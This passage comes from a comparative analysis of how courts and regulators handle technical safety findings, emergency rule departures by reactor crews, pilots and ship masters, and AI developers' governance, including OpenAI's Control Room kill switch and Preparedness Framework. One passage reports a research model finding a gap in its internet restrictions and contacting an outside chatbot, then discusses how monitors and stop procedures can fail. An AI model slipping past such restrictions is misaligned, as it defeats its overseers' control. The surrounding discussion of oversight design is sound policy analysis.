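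Keen's dismissal exposes a weakness in the *Pfizer* rule. The rule requires an official to explain any departure from the experts' opinion, but it does not stop a government from replacing the head of the body that gives that opinion. A successor who has watched that happen may give more convenient advice, which the government can follow without having to explain itself. Canada could reduce that danger by giving the commission's president the same protection from dismissal that its members already have.

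## Courts and tribunals reviewing technical safety findings

In the emergency contraception case, Judge Korman compared the government's reasons with evidence that the FDA's scientists had already judged, rather than running his own inquiry. Judges can also hear the evidence afresh and reach their own safety finding.

The two approaches can give opposite results for the gas plant. Suppose the regulator accepts the engineers' estimate of 3 major releases per 100,000 years, three times the legal limit, and refuses a permit. The owner's expert has new soil data and estimates 0.9. A court that checks only how the regulator reached its finding will ask whether it considered the new data and had a sensible reason for rejecting them. If so, the refusal stands, even if the judges found 0.9 more convincing. A court that substitutes its own finding will question both sides' engineers and choose a figure.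 If it chooses 0.9, the plant meets the limit.

The first court defers to the regulator's technical findings, usually because few judges have technical training, whereas most members of the NRC's licensing boards do. As a result, a company or a neighbour who thinks the regulator got the engineering wrong may find nobody independent to decide the point.

### Predictions about nuclear waste

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to examine and disclose the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but leaves the decision to the agency. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor drew up a table of the environmental effects of producing a typical reactor's fuel and disposing of the waste, so that licensing boards would not have to work them out for each plant. They assumed in the table that no long-lived waste would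 escape from a sealed underground repository. The NRC admitted that water might get in and carry radioactive material out, but it thought this unlikely and did not let the boards weigh the uncertainty when licensing individual reactors.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the table. The D.C. Circuit struck it down, reasoning that a risk the boards had to ignore could never affect a decision. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). Justice O'Connor wrote that the NRC was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". The court only had to check that the NRC had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts it found to its choice.

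O'Connor gave two other reasons, which make the ruling narrower than those phrases suggest. The NRC was not using the assumption to choose a repository site or a disposal method, since separate programmes did that. It had also balanced the optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository. Nobody in the case seriously disputed that a repository would probably not leak. An agency that relied on a contested prediction as its main reason for calling a plant safe would have a weaker claim to the same deference.

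Later in the opinion, O'Connor called the same assumption "a policy judgment". Both descriptions fit, because the NRC had predicted that the waste would stay put and had also decided that the remaining doubt should not count in individual licensing decisions. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had wanted the agency to say openly whether it should license reactors at all while the waste problem was unsolved. The court deferred to the table as a whole, which gave the NRC's choice about acceptable risk the same protection as its scientific prediction.

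### Who interprets the statute

For forty years American courts also deferred to agencies on many legal questions. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, from a 1984 air pollution case, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency responsible for it. The US Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a fisheries rule. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" themselves. In his view a statute has one best meaning, and judges must find it even if the words are technical. An agency's reading may persuade them, especially if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but it cannot bind them.

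Justice Kagan, dissenting, gave the example of a statute that has the FDA regulate proteins as biological products. Someone has to decide whether a chain of amino acids needs a specific, defined sequence to count as a protein. Kagan knew few judges who would feel confident deciding this, whereas the FDA probably has scores of scientists who could. Roberts replied that courts have always handled technical statutes with the help of the parties and the agency. He is right that judges can learn what an amino acid is, but Kagan's harder point is that "protein" may still have two reasonable definitions after they do. Choosing between them depends more on scientific judgement or policy than on skill with legal texts.

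Under the Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright ruling, courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy, which the Administrative Procedure Act tells them to review leniently. Congress can also give an agency the power to define a term. Chief Justice Roberts cited a law that makes nuclear companies report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines that phrase in its regulations. A court would check that the definition stayed within the statute and that the NRC had reasoned properly. Broad words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can give an agency similar discretion. "Adequate protection" is probably another such term, although the D.C. Circuit has shown that judges may still bar an agency from considering a factor such as cost.

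A different precedent would apply to the argument over the BWRX-300, because the NRC's managers and engineers disagreed about a regulation, not a statute. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court let judges defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if the text is still genuinely ambiguous after they have analysed it themselves. The reading must also be the agency's official position, so a letter that the NRC had retitled a "staff response" might not qualify.

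### A railway in Utah

In 2025 the Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railway lines, had published an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages before approving the line. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval because the report contained too little analysis of the extra oil drilling that the railway might encourage and of refining the oil on the Gulf Coast.

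The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with three justices agreeing only with the result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. In his opinion, reproduced in part in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Justice Kavanaugh instructed courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and contents of an environmental report.

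NEPA requires these reports to be "detailed", and Kavanaugh used that word to show how courts and agencies divide the work. A court decides what the word means, but the agency largely decides which details go into a particular report, as *Seven County v. Eagle County*, a commentary by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, explains. An article for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, suggested that this decision and the one on statutes might be "opposite sides of the same coin". The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* includes how much groundwater modelling is enough among the questions for the agency.

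Others doubt that the division is so clear. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) criticises the court for extending the deference from the nuclear waste case to mixed questions. The criticism is fair because the dispute about oil drilling was mixed. Kavanaugh deferred to the board on the scope of its report, but he also interpreted NEPA himself and concluded that the board had to cover only the railway. Deference and his own interpretation both favoured the board, so lower courts have little guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

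If the gas plant's regulator had to defend its choice of which point in the engineers' range to compare with the limit, the outcome would depend on how judges classified the question. If they treat it as a question about what the statute means, they will choose the point themselves. If they treat it as a judgement about uncertain evidence, the regulator's choice will stand as long as it gives a sound reason. Because the evidence is the same either way, each side's lawyers will spend much of their effort arguing about the classification. Marotta makes a similar point about the railway in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, where the board won deference because the court treated the questions as factual. A legislature could avoid much of this argument by stating in the statute who chooses.

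A challenger who wins the classification argument may still not stop the project. *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that a court that finds a NEPA error need not cancel the approval while the agency corrects its report. That makes some sense because NEPA only requires agencies to study and disclose effects. Leaving a reactor's approval in place would be much harder to justify if the court had found that the NRC misunderstood the safety standard itself.

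### The helideck stairs

In a British appeal about an offshore platform, a tribunal substituted its own finding for an inspector's. In April 2013 the inspector and three specialist colleagues visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea. They thought corrosion had weakened the stairs and walkways to the helideck so badly that somebody might fall through. The inspector served a prohibition notice, which bans an activity until the company has dealt with the danger. This is a stop power, because the inspector needs only to believe there is a risk of serious personal injury. Disobeying the notice is a crime.

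Chevron appealed to an employment tribunal and in July had the metalwork removed and tested. All of it passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had hit with a fire axe to see how corroded it was. The tribunal would have upheld the notice with some changes if it had considered only what the inspector knew or should have known in April. After reading the test results, it found that there had been no risk and cancelled the notice.

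The inspector argued that the tribunal should have ignored the tests. He relied on a 2015 English Court of Appeal ruling, in which Lord Justice Laws reasoned that an inspector may be right to act on an apparent danger even if later events show there was none. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), all five UK Supreme Court judges sided with Chevron. Lady Black explained that a company appeals against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal must decide what the risk actually was when the inspector served the notice. It can use any relevant evidence, including evidence that appeared later. Repairing the stairs afterwards doesn't help a company's appeal, because the tribunal considers their condition at the time of the notice.

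Lawyers who advise companies saw the ruling as an opportunity. Gunnyeon (2018), in *HSE appeals*, told Scottish solicitors that notices had been hard to overturn even when a company could show there had been no risk, and that the ruling at least gave companies a way to try. Clancy, in *HSE enforcement*, asked whether to expect more notices and more appeals. The ruling arguably weakens inspectors, because a large company can pay for laboratory tests and experts, while an inspector may have only a few hours on a platform. An inspector who expects to lose to the company's experts on appeal might hesitate to stop the work. The inspector in the case also objected that longer appeals would use up the regulator's staff and money.

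Lady Black thought inspectors might instead feel "less inhibited" about serving a notice, since a tribunal could correct any mistake. The notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it, and breaking it is an offence even if the tribunal later cancels the notice. She added that an inspector has no power to withdraw a notice that took effect immediately. If tribunals had to ignore later evidence, a company could remain under a ban because of a danger that everyone now agreed had never existed.

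Her argument is better because the ruling leaves the inspector's power intact when workers need it. By the same reasoning, an inspector could use later tests to show that the metal was weaker than he had thought. But inspectors will still become cautious, whatever the judges say about blame, if their own managers treat every cancelled notice as a failure.

### Reactor permits in Germany and Japan

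German administrative courts usually decide for themselves what a broad legal term requires in a particular case. They made an exception for nuclear risk after a long dispute over a reactor planned at Wyhl. The law allowed a permit only if the applicant had taken the precautions that the state of science and technology required. In 1977 a court in Freiburg annulled the first construction permit because the design had no concrete shield to contain a burst pressure vessel. A higher court heard extensive expert evidence, concluded that the reactor did not need the shield, and in 1982 ruled for the licensing authority.

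The Federal Administrative Court upheld the permit in December 1985. It held that the statute made the licensing authority responsible for assessing the risk. Judges should check that the authority had investigated thoroughly and used cautious, non-arbitrary assumptions, but should not replace its view of a scientific dispute with their own. The court also required the authority to consider every scientifically tenable view and not just follow the majority of experts. Under this test, the Freiburg judges could have asked whether the authority had properly studied the risk of a burst, but could not have decided for themselves that the reactor needed a shield.

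The Wyhl reactor was never built, but judges have used the approach from that case to cancel another reactor's permit. In 1998 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the annulment of a permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor near Koblenz because the authority had not investigated the earthquake risk properly. The judges did not have to decide whether an earthquake would damage the reactor. The German constitution promises a court hearing to anyone whose rights the state violates, but neighbours who dispute only the authority's conclusion, and not the evidence it studied, benefit less from that promise than other litigants do.

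Japan's Supreme Court adopted a similar test in October 1992, when it rejected residents' challenge to the permit for a reactor at Ikata, on the island of Shikoku. The court told judges to ask whether the government's safety standards were unreasonable, or whether the expert committee that applied them had made an error too serious to overlook, rather than make their own safety assessment. They should use current scientific knowledge to decide, so a permit that looked sound when the government granted it could fail years later.

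The Ikata judgment also made it easier for residents to prove their case. They formally had the burden of showing that the government's decision was unreasonable, but the government held all the safety documents. The court therefore required the government to first produce its standards, reasoning and supporting material. If it did not, judges should presume that the decision was unreasonable. This is a sensible answer to the problem the shuttle's engineers had faced at NASA, where they needed evidence that only the programme could give them.

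### The Takahama injunction

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which wrote stricter standards and approved two reactors at Takahama under them. The operator, Kansai Electric, restarted both, but one soon shut down automatically because of a fault. On 9 March 2016, while the other was running, the Otsu District Court issued a provisional order barring the company from operating either reactor. Residents of neighbouring Shiga prefecture had requested the order, arguing that an accident would violate their personal rights. They sued the company and did not challenge the regulator's approval. The company shut down the running reactor the next day, the first time a Japanese court had stopped one in operation.

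The Otsu judges borrowed the idea that whoever holds the evidence should produce it first, and applied it to Kansai Electric. They did not accept the regulator's approval as sufficient proof of safety. In their view, the company had not adequately explained how it had estimated the strongest likely earthquake, how it would cope with a severe accident, or what it had changed because of Fukushima. They were also concerned about evacuation plans, which the regulator's reactor standards did not cover.

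The Osaka High Court lifted the order on 28 March 2017, and both reactors were running again by the summer. The court thought the company had done enough by showing with proper evidence that the reactors met the regulator's standards. The residents then had to show that the standards, or the regulator's application of them, were unreasonable, and they had not. The Osaka court thus gave the regulator's approval much more weight than the Otsu court had.

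The Osaka approach is closer to the Ikata judgment and makes it less likely that a reactor's permission to operate will depend on which judges hear the case. The risk is real, because a court in Fukui had barred the same two reactors from operating in April 2015 and other judges had lifted that order in December. But the approach works only if the regulator is reliable, and Fukushima had given residents good reason to doubt that official approval meant safety. The Otsu court was most persuasive on evacuation, where the judges had no expert finding to defer to because no regulator had approved the evacuation plans as part of its reactor review.

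### Comparing the tests

| Court | What it may examine | What evidence counts | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court, on a technical finding | Whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation | Normally the record the agency had | Set the decision aside, or return it for correction while it stays in force |
| US federal court, on a statute | The best meaning of the words | The text and its context, with the agency's view as guidance | The same |
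| British employment tribunal | Whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice | Anything relevant to that date, including later tests | Affirm, change or cancel the notice |
| German administrative court | Whether the authority investigated properly and used cautious assumptions | Normally what was known when the authority decided | Annul the permit |
| Japanese court, on a permit | Whether the standards or the expert review were seriously flawed | Current scientific knowledge | Annul the permit |
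| Japanese court, on an injunction | Whether the operator has shown that the reactor is safe enough | Both sides' evidence, with disputed weight for the regulator's approval | Order the operator to stop |

Like the American and German tests, the EU's *Pfizer* rule concerns the quality of an official's reasons and leaves the decision with the official.

The British tribunal could safely make its own finding because a laboratory could settle the question by testing the stairs. No laboratory can show that a salt bed will hold nuclear waste for thousands of years, so a judge's own finding on that would only add another opinion. Deference therefore makes most sense for questions like this, which Weinberg called trans-scientific. However, an agency can also most easily present a choice about acceptable risk as a scientific result when the question is trans-scientific. Judges can guard against this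 without doing any science by refusing to defer until the agency has stated which assumption determined its conclusion and what it would have concluded under the main alternative.

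## When safety judgement may set a legal rule aside

Some laws let a qualified person break a rule in an emergency. For example, a pilot with smoke in the cockpit has only minutes to act, and a rule that normally protects her passengers may keep her from the nearest runway. Because the law grants this power in advance, she needs neither a lawyer's clearance nor a waiver from the regulator. She may have to justify her decision later, and courts usually review safety decisions months or years afterwards.

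### Reactor operators

A US reactor licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the company runs the plant. Suppose they require a valve to stay shut while the reactor is hot. During an accident, opening that valve is the only way the crew can see to get cooling water to the core.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets the company open the valve. According to *Facility licensee requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, a company may take "reasonable action" outside its licence in an emergency if it is needed immediately to protect the public and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". The same conditions apply under both 50.54(x) and Part 53, a newer set of reactor regulations. The NRC's commissioners voted 5–0 in July 1982 to publish the proposed 50.54(x), which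 the NRC described as a clarification of its existing regulations.

The word "apparent" protects a crew that acts on what it can see at the time. If an engineer finds a lawful alternative a week later, the departure was still permitted, as long as nobody could reasonably have been expected to spot it during the accident.

NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies 50.54(y), which requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone carries it out. A senior operator is someone the NRC has examined and licensed to direct a control room crew. The company can ask for more signatures, but an executive without that licence cannot approve the departure alone. Once a plant has permanently closed and the company has removed the fuel from the reactor, a certified fuel handler can approve the departure instead.

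The company does not need the agency's permission first, as NRC enforcement guidance confirms. It must notify the NRC as soon as practical, within an hour at most, and send a written report within 60 days. The power covers only licence conditions and technical specifications, so it would not excuse a company that broke a statute.

### Pilots

The pilot in command of an aircraft in the United States has a broader power and needs nobody's approval to use it. Under 14 CFR 91.3(b) (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), she may deviate from any of the general flight rules in Part 91 during an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". If an engine catches fire, she can descend through airspace she has no clearance to enter. Once the fire is out and the aircraft is flying normally, she has to follow the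 rules again.

The pilot must send a written report only if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. Air traffic control needs to know much sooner, because other aircraft may be in the way. The FAA's manual for pilots, *Emergency Procedures* (2015), therefore requires a pilot who departs from a clearance to tell controllers as soon as possible and get an amended one.

### Ships' masters

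Regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, protects any decision that is necessary, in the professional judgement of the ship's master, to keep people safe at sea and prevent harm to the marine environment. In the text reproduced on shipinspection.eu, the owner, the charterer, the operating company and "any other person" must not prevent or restrict such a decision. A master who judges it necessary can shelter from a storm in a bay, even if the owner has ordered him to keep to schedule.

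The regulation does not require an emergency, prior approval or a later report, and it does not explicitly allow the master to break another safety rule. It mostly protects him from commercial pressure, which may be the more common danger at sea. *Master's discretion* (2024) discusses it alongside another SOLAS regulation, XI-2/8, which comes closer to allowing a departure from the rules in an emergency. If safety and security requirements conflict, the master must put the ship's safety first. He may adopt temporary security measures, and must immediately inform the country where the ship is registered.

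The master's protection proved limited for Arne Rinnan, captain of the Norwegian freighter *Tampa*, in August 2001. He had rescued more than 430 people, most of them Afghan asylum seekers, from a failing boat in the Indian Ocean. Australia told him to stay out of its waters around Christmas Island. On 29 August he entered them anyway because he feared for the health of the people on board, and Australian soldiers boarded the ship. The government disputed that anyone needed urgent evacuation.

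Rinnan's employer supported him, so a rule against interference by owners was little help. It is doubtful whether "any other person" includes a government. *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, from the Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions, put an earlier version of the rule into British law but left harbour masters' powers intact. That version covered decisions necessary for safe navigation. In 2004, partly because of the *Tampa*, governments amended SOLAS to make states cooperate in landing people rescued by ships. The same amendments created regulation V/34-1 and widened the master's discretion to cover safety of life at sea.

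### What the rules have in common

| Rule | Who may act | Trigger | Approval needed | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | The company that holds the reactor licence | An emergency, with no adequate permitted action immediately apparent | A licensed senior operator, beforehand | To the NRC within an hour, then in writing |
| 14 CFR 91.3(b) | The pilot in command | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | None | To controllers if she leaves a clearance; in writing if the FAA asks |
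| SOLAS V/34-1 | The ship's master | The master's judgement that a decision is necessary for safety or the environment | None | None under this rule |

The reactor and flight rules both give the decision to a named role, apply only when there is immediate danger, limit how far the departure can go and let the regulator examine it later. SOLAS V/34-1 also gives the decision to a named role and includes a test of necessity, but it does not limit the departure or provide for the regulator to examine it later.

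The requirement of immediate danger separates an emergency departure from a waiver. Someone who has time to ask for a waiver should ask. Canada's government could not have justified restarting the Chalk River reactor under a rule like the American one. The isotope shortage was urgent, but the operator still had weeks to present its safety case to the regulator.

Naming a role gives the decision to a trained person who is already there, and lets investigators know whom to question. People in these roles also tend to have good reasons to be careful. Pilots and ships' masters share the danger with everyone on board, and a reactor crew works beside the reactor. A chief executive who releases an AI model over his engineers' objections takes much less of the risk himself and may earn a great deal from the release.

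Later review is the weakest part of the design, especially for pilots, since the FAA may never ask for a report. If pilots keep breaking the same rule for good reasons, the rule probably needs rewriting, but without routine reports the regulator may not notice. The NRC avoids that problem by requiring reports, which add little work because departures from a reactor licence are rare.

### Why stopping is easier than permitting

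Section 22 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets an inspector who believes there is a risk of serious personal injury stop an activity by serving a prohibition notice, even if he does not think the company is breaking any regulation. An inspector used this power over Chevron's helideck stairs.

By contrast, the inspector must believe that the company is breaking the law before serving an improvement notice, which orders it to correct a breach by a deadline. A company that appeals against an improvement notice can wait for the result before complying, but it must normally obey a prohibition notice during the appeal.

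The law requires so little proof because halting work can be the better choice even when an accident is unlikely. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a crane will collapse this week. Halting it for the week would cost £50,000, while a collapse would do £20 million of harm. Leaving it running therefore has an expected cost of £200,000, and halting it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.25 per cent. If the inspector had to show that a collapse was more likely than not, he could almost never act in time. The drawback of a low threshold is that, at a 1 per cent risk, 99 out of 100 halts will prove unnecessary.

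Permission justifies a higher standard of proof because it can last for decades, and the risk adds up over that time. The applicant also holds most of the evidence and profits from approval. A wrongful stop is also easier to correct than a wrongful permission, because a company that loses money can appeal and start again, but nobody can reverse a fatal accident.

The main objection is that wrongful stops also hurt people. While the Chalk River reactor was shut, patients went without medical isotopes. Stopping may not make the plant safer, either. The NRC recognises in its guidance that enforcing a technical specification can cause an "unnecessary transient" (an abrupt change in the plant's operating conditions) or a shutdown that brings no matching safety benefit.

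In those cases, the NRC can agree to suspend enforcement of the requirement for a set time. According to older NRC guidance, the company is still violating its licence, and the agency should consider penalties for whatever caused the problem. This keeps companies from benefiting from poor maintenance. The company must ask the NRC first, while a crew acting under 50.54(x) in an emergency does not have to.

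The power to stop an operation works best when stopping leaves everyone safe. Workers who keep off corroded stairs, for example, cannot fall through them. But a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a ship in a storm still has to be steered. The people in charge cannot escape danger by doing nothing, which is probably why these industries also need the power to depart from legal rules in an emergency.

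### What AI developers have

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks and has no emergency clause like the one for reactors. Suppose the AI company with the leaking filter discovers the fault after release. Its engineers could install a better filter that night, but its framework requires a week's review of any change to the safeguards. The company could write an emergency clause into its framework that lets a named engineer install the filter and explain the decision the next day. The clause should cover only changes that tighten safeguards or restrict access to the model. Otherwise, an executive might try to treat a missed launch date as an emergency.

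Powers to stop AI work are more developed. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI described a system that can halt model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a research job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers all research inference (running a model to produce output), whether for training, evaluation or data processing.

Each job gets an identification number. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model uses this number to check with Control Room that the job is still authorised. After a stop order, Control Room refuses further requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is trying to eliminate the delay.

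Either a researcher or a monitoring system can order the stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the monitor is an AI model that watches the one in training. A job can therefore end without a person's agreement. The rest of the research program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. Cutting off the output protects against a program that fails to shut itself down. It would not undo anything the model had already done, such as starting software on another computer.

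OpenAI already had a procedure, which it described in August, for sending alerts to its safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the inference it covered.

An incident in September showed how such a procedure can fail. A research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, said the failed automatic stop caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Control Room should fix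 the mechanical fault. But its 35 seconds begin only when the monitor triggers a stop or a person decides on one, so a reviewer who is unsure of their authority could still delay the stop for hours.

Wrongful stops should usually do less harm in AI research than at a reactor, since a halted experiment mostly wastes computing time and delays the researchers. OpenAI can therefore reasonably have Control Room refuse every request if the service breaks down, even though an ordinary fault would then halt harmless work. A sudden stop could do more damage to a hospital or power company that relied on a released model. OpenAI has separate systems for taking released models down, and its board's power to halt a release is separate from both.

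False alarms still matter, because researchers who keep losing work to them will press for a less sensitive monitor. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many stops follow false alerts. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor is too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

It is also unclear who may restart a stopped job. Control Room records the job as terminated, and Raj reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. If a researcher can start an identical job under a new number, using the same safety case, the stop may last only a few minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar freedom for some staff who used a model internally for long tasks. When the monitor paused a session, the user could resume it after deciding that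 the alarm was false. This is convenient, but it leaves the decision with the person who wants the work finished.

A British prohibition notice is a better model because it specifies what the company must fix before resuming. OpenAI did something similar after the September incident. According to The Insider, it resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. After an ordinary stop, a safety engineer outside the research team could record what caused the alert and what has changed, then approve the restart. This should take minutes if the alarm was false.

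## Who may overrule a safety finding inside an AI developer

OpenAI can stop a research job in seconds, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to train further or sell takes weeks. The chief executive makes that decision with evidence from the company's engineers. Under agreements reached in October 2025, a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can stop a release he has approved.

### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

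OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's safety framework for the most serious risks. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and a model's ability to speed up AI research, and it sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

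Suppose the AI company with the leaking filter had adopted this framework. Its engineers would test the update and write a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report would describe the filter, how well it works and how much risk remains. Both reports would go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments.

This group has technical authority over the findings. It approves the accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can also ask for more tests. If the filter let through one harmful request in twenty, the group could find it inadequate and recommend a release limited to vetted customers.

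The group only advises on what the company does next. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The group therefore lacks even a power of concurrence, since its silence does not delay a decision. The framework would allow him to override the group by releasing the update while the group still considered the filter inadequate.

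The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the chair settles any question the group cannot. At NASA, an engineer who holds technical authority is at least appraised by someone outside the programme she checks, but OpenAI's framework gives the chair no similar protection.

OpenAI handles the general counsel's question better than the hypothetical company does, because its Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The framework also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, so the engineers' test results would matter more than the amount of extra training. A lawyer's memo alone could not end the review. The chief executive could still release the model, but he would be accepting a risk that someone had assessed.

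Lawyers have no stated role in any of these steps. OpenAI does not specify the professions of the group's members, so some may be lawyers. The framework also assigns no one to interpret its other important phrases, including an instruction to "halt further development" of some Critical models.

OpenAI's provisions for dissent are limited. The company promises to record the group's decisions and reasons, to give employees a summary on request and to investigate reported violations. But its chief executive can reject the group's advice without responding in writing, whereas NASA's managers must give a written answer to a formal dissent. OpenAI also does not specify how a member who disagrees with the chair can take the matter to the board.

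The chief executive can also change the rule. The group reviews proposed amendments to the framework, but he decides on them in the usual way. One clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. In the gas plant example, this would be like raising the limit because a neighbouring plant leaks more. The duty to announce the change is valuable because it would let outsiders see that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards.

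### The committee that can stop a release

Under the 2025 framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, but the board holds the power to reverse them. The committee's position became stronger when OpenAI restructured that October. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

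The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and AI policy campaigners who considered it a major loss for the public. The concessions put the committee under the nonprofit's board and let it require safety mitigations, including halting a release. They also provided for a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the corporation's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

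The committee can stop a model that the chief executive wants to release, but under the published terms it cannot release one that he has held back. A British inspector's power to stop work is one-sided in the same way.

The contract that sets out the approval right is not public, and OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety or security matter. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the corporation's lawyers decide whether such a contract falls within the committee's remit, they can limit the committee's authority without disputing any of its technical judgements.

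The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by requesting more data, and he reported no pushback.

The committee does affect releases, but how much authority it has is unclear from the testimony. Kolter spoke of requests, not orders. The public does not know which models he meant, whether the delays came before or after the agreements, or whether management had planned to go ahead against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A company that accepts every request may do so because it respects the committee, or because the committee asks only for delays that cause it little trouble.

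The independence of OpenAI's safety committee is also incomplete. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board and not the corporation's. The agreements required a second by late October, but OpenAI had not yet named one when Not For Private Gain published its report. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that it had its own staff. The agreements require the corporation to supply the nonprofit's personnel and resources free of charge. Similarly, NASA's shuttle programme paid for its own safety oversight.

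### The framework that California can enforce

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment and internal governance, but mostly leaves the content to the developer. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The developer therefore writes most of the rule that the state will enforce against it, which gives it a reason to promise less than it intends to do.

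In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from legislation and does not depend on the computing thresholds set there.

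One reasonable argument for this is that legal definitions differ between California and Europe, and engineers shouldn't have to rewrite their risk categories whenever a legislature changes one. Companies might also stop making voluntary promises if they faced a penalty for breaking any of them.

Not For Private Gain calls the new legal document a "watered-down version" of the old one. Its best example of an omission is the duty to stop development. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough. The legal document contains no such promise. It allows development to continue where the remaining risk is acceptable, but its explicit prohibition applies only to deployment. It also deals mainly with models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases.

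Their complaint about outside testing is weaker, because in practice OpenAI could decline such testing under either document. In the legal document, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. In the Preparedness Framework, it says that it "will" work with third parties, but only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants the testing and suitable testers are available.

The campaigners also object that the legal document does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. The document mentions the group's recommendations and refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. A court might have to decide whether that reference makes the framework's procedures enforceable. Even if it does, those procedures give the chief executive the final decision.

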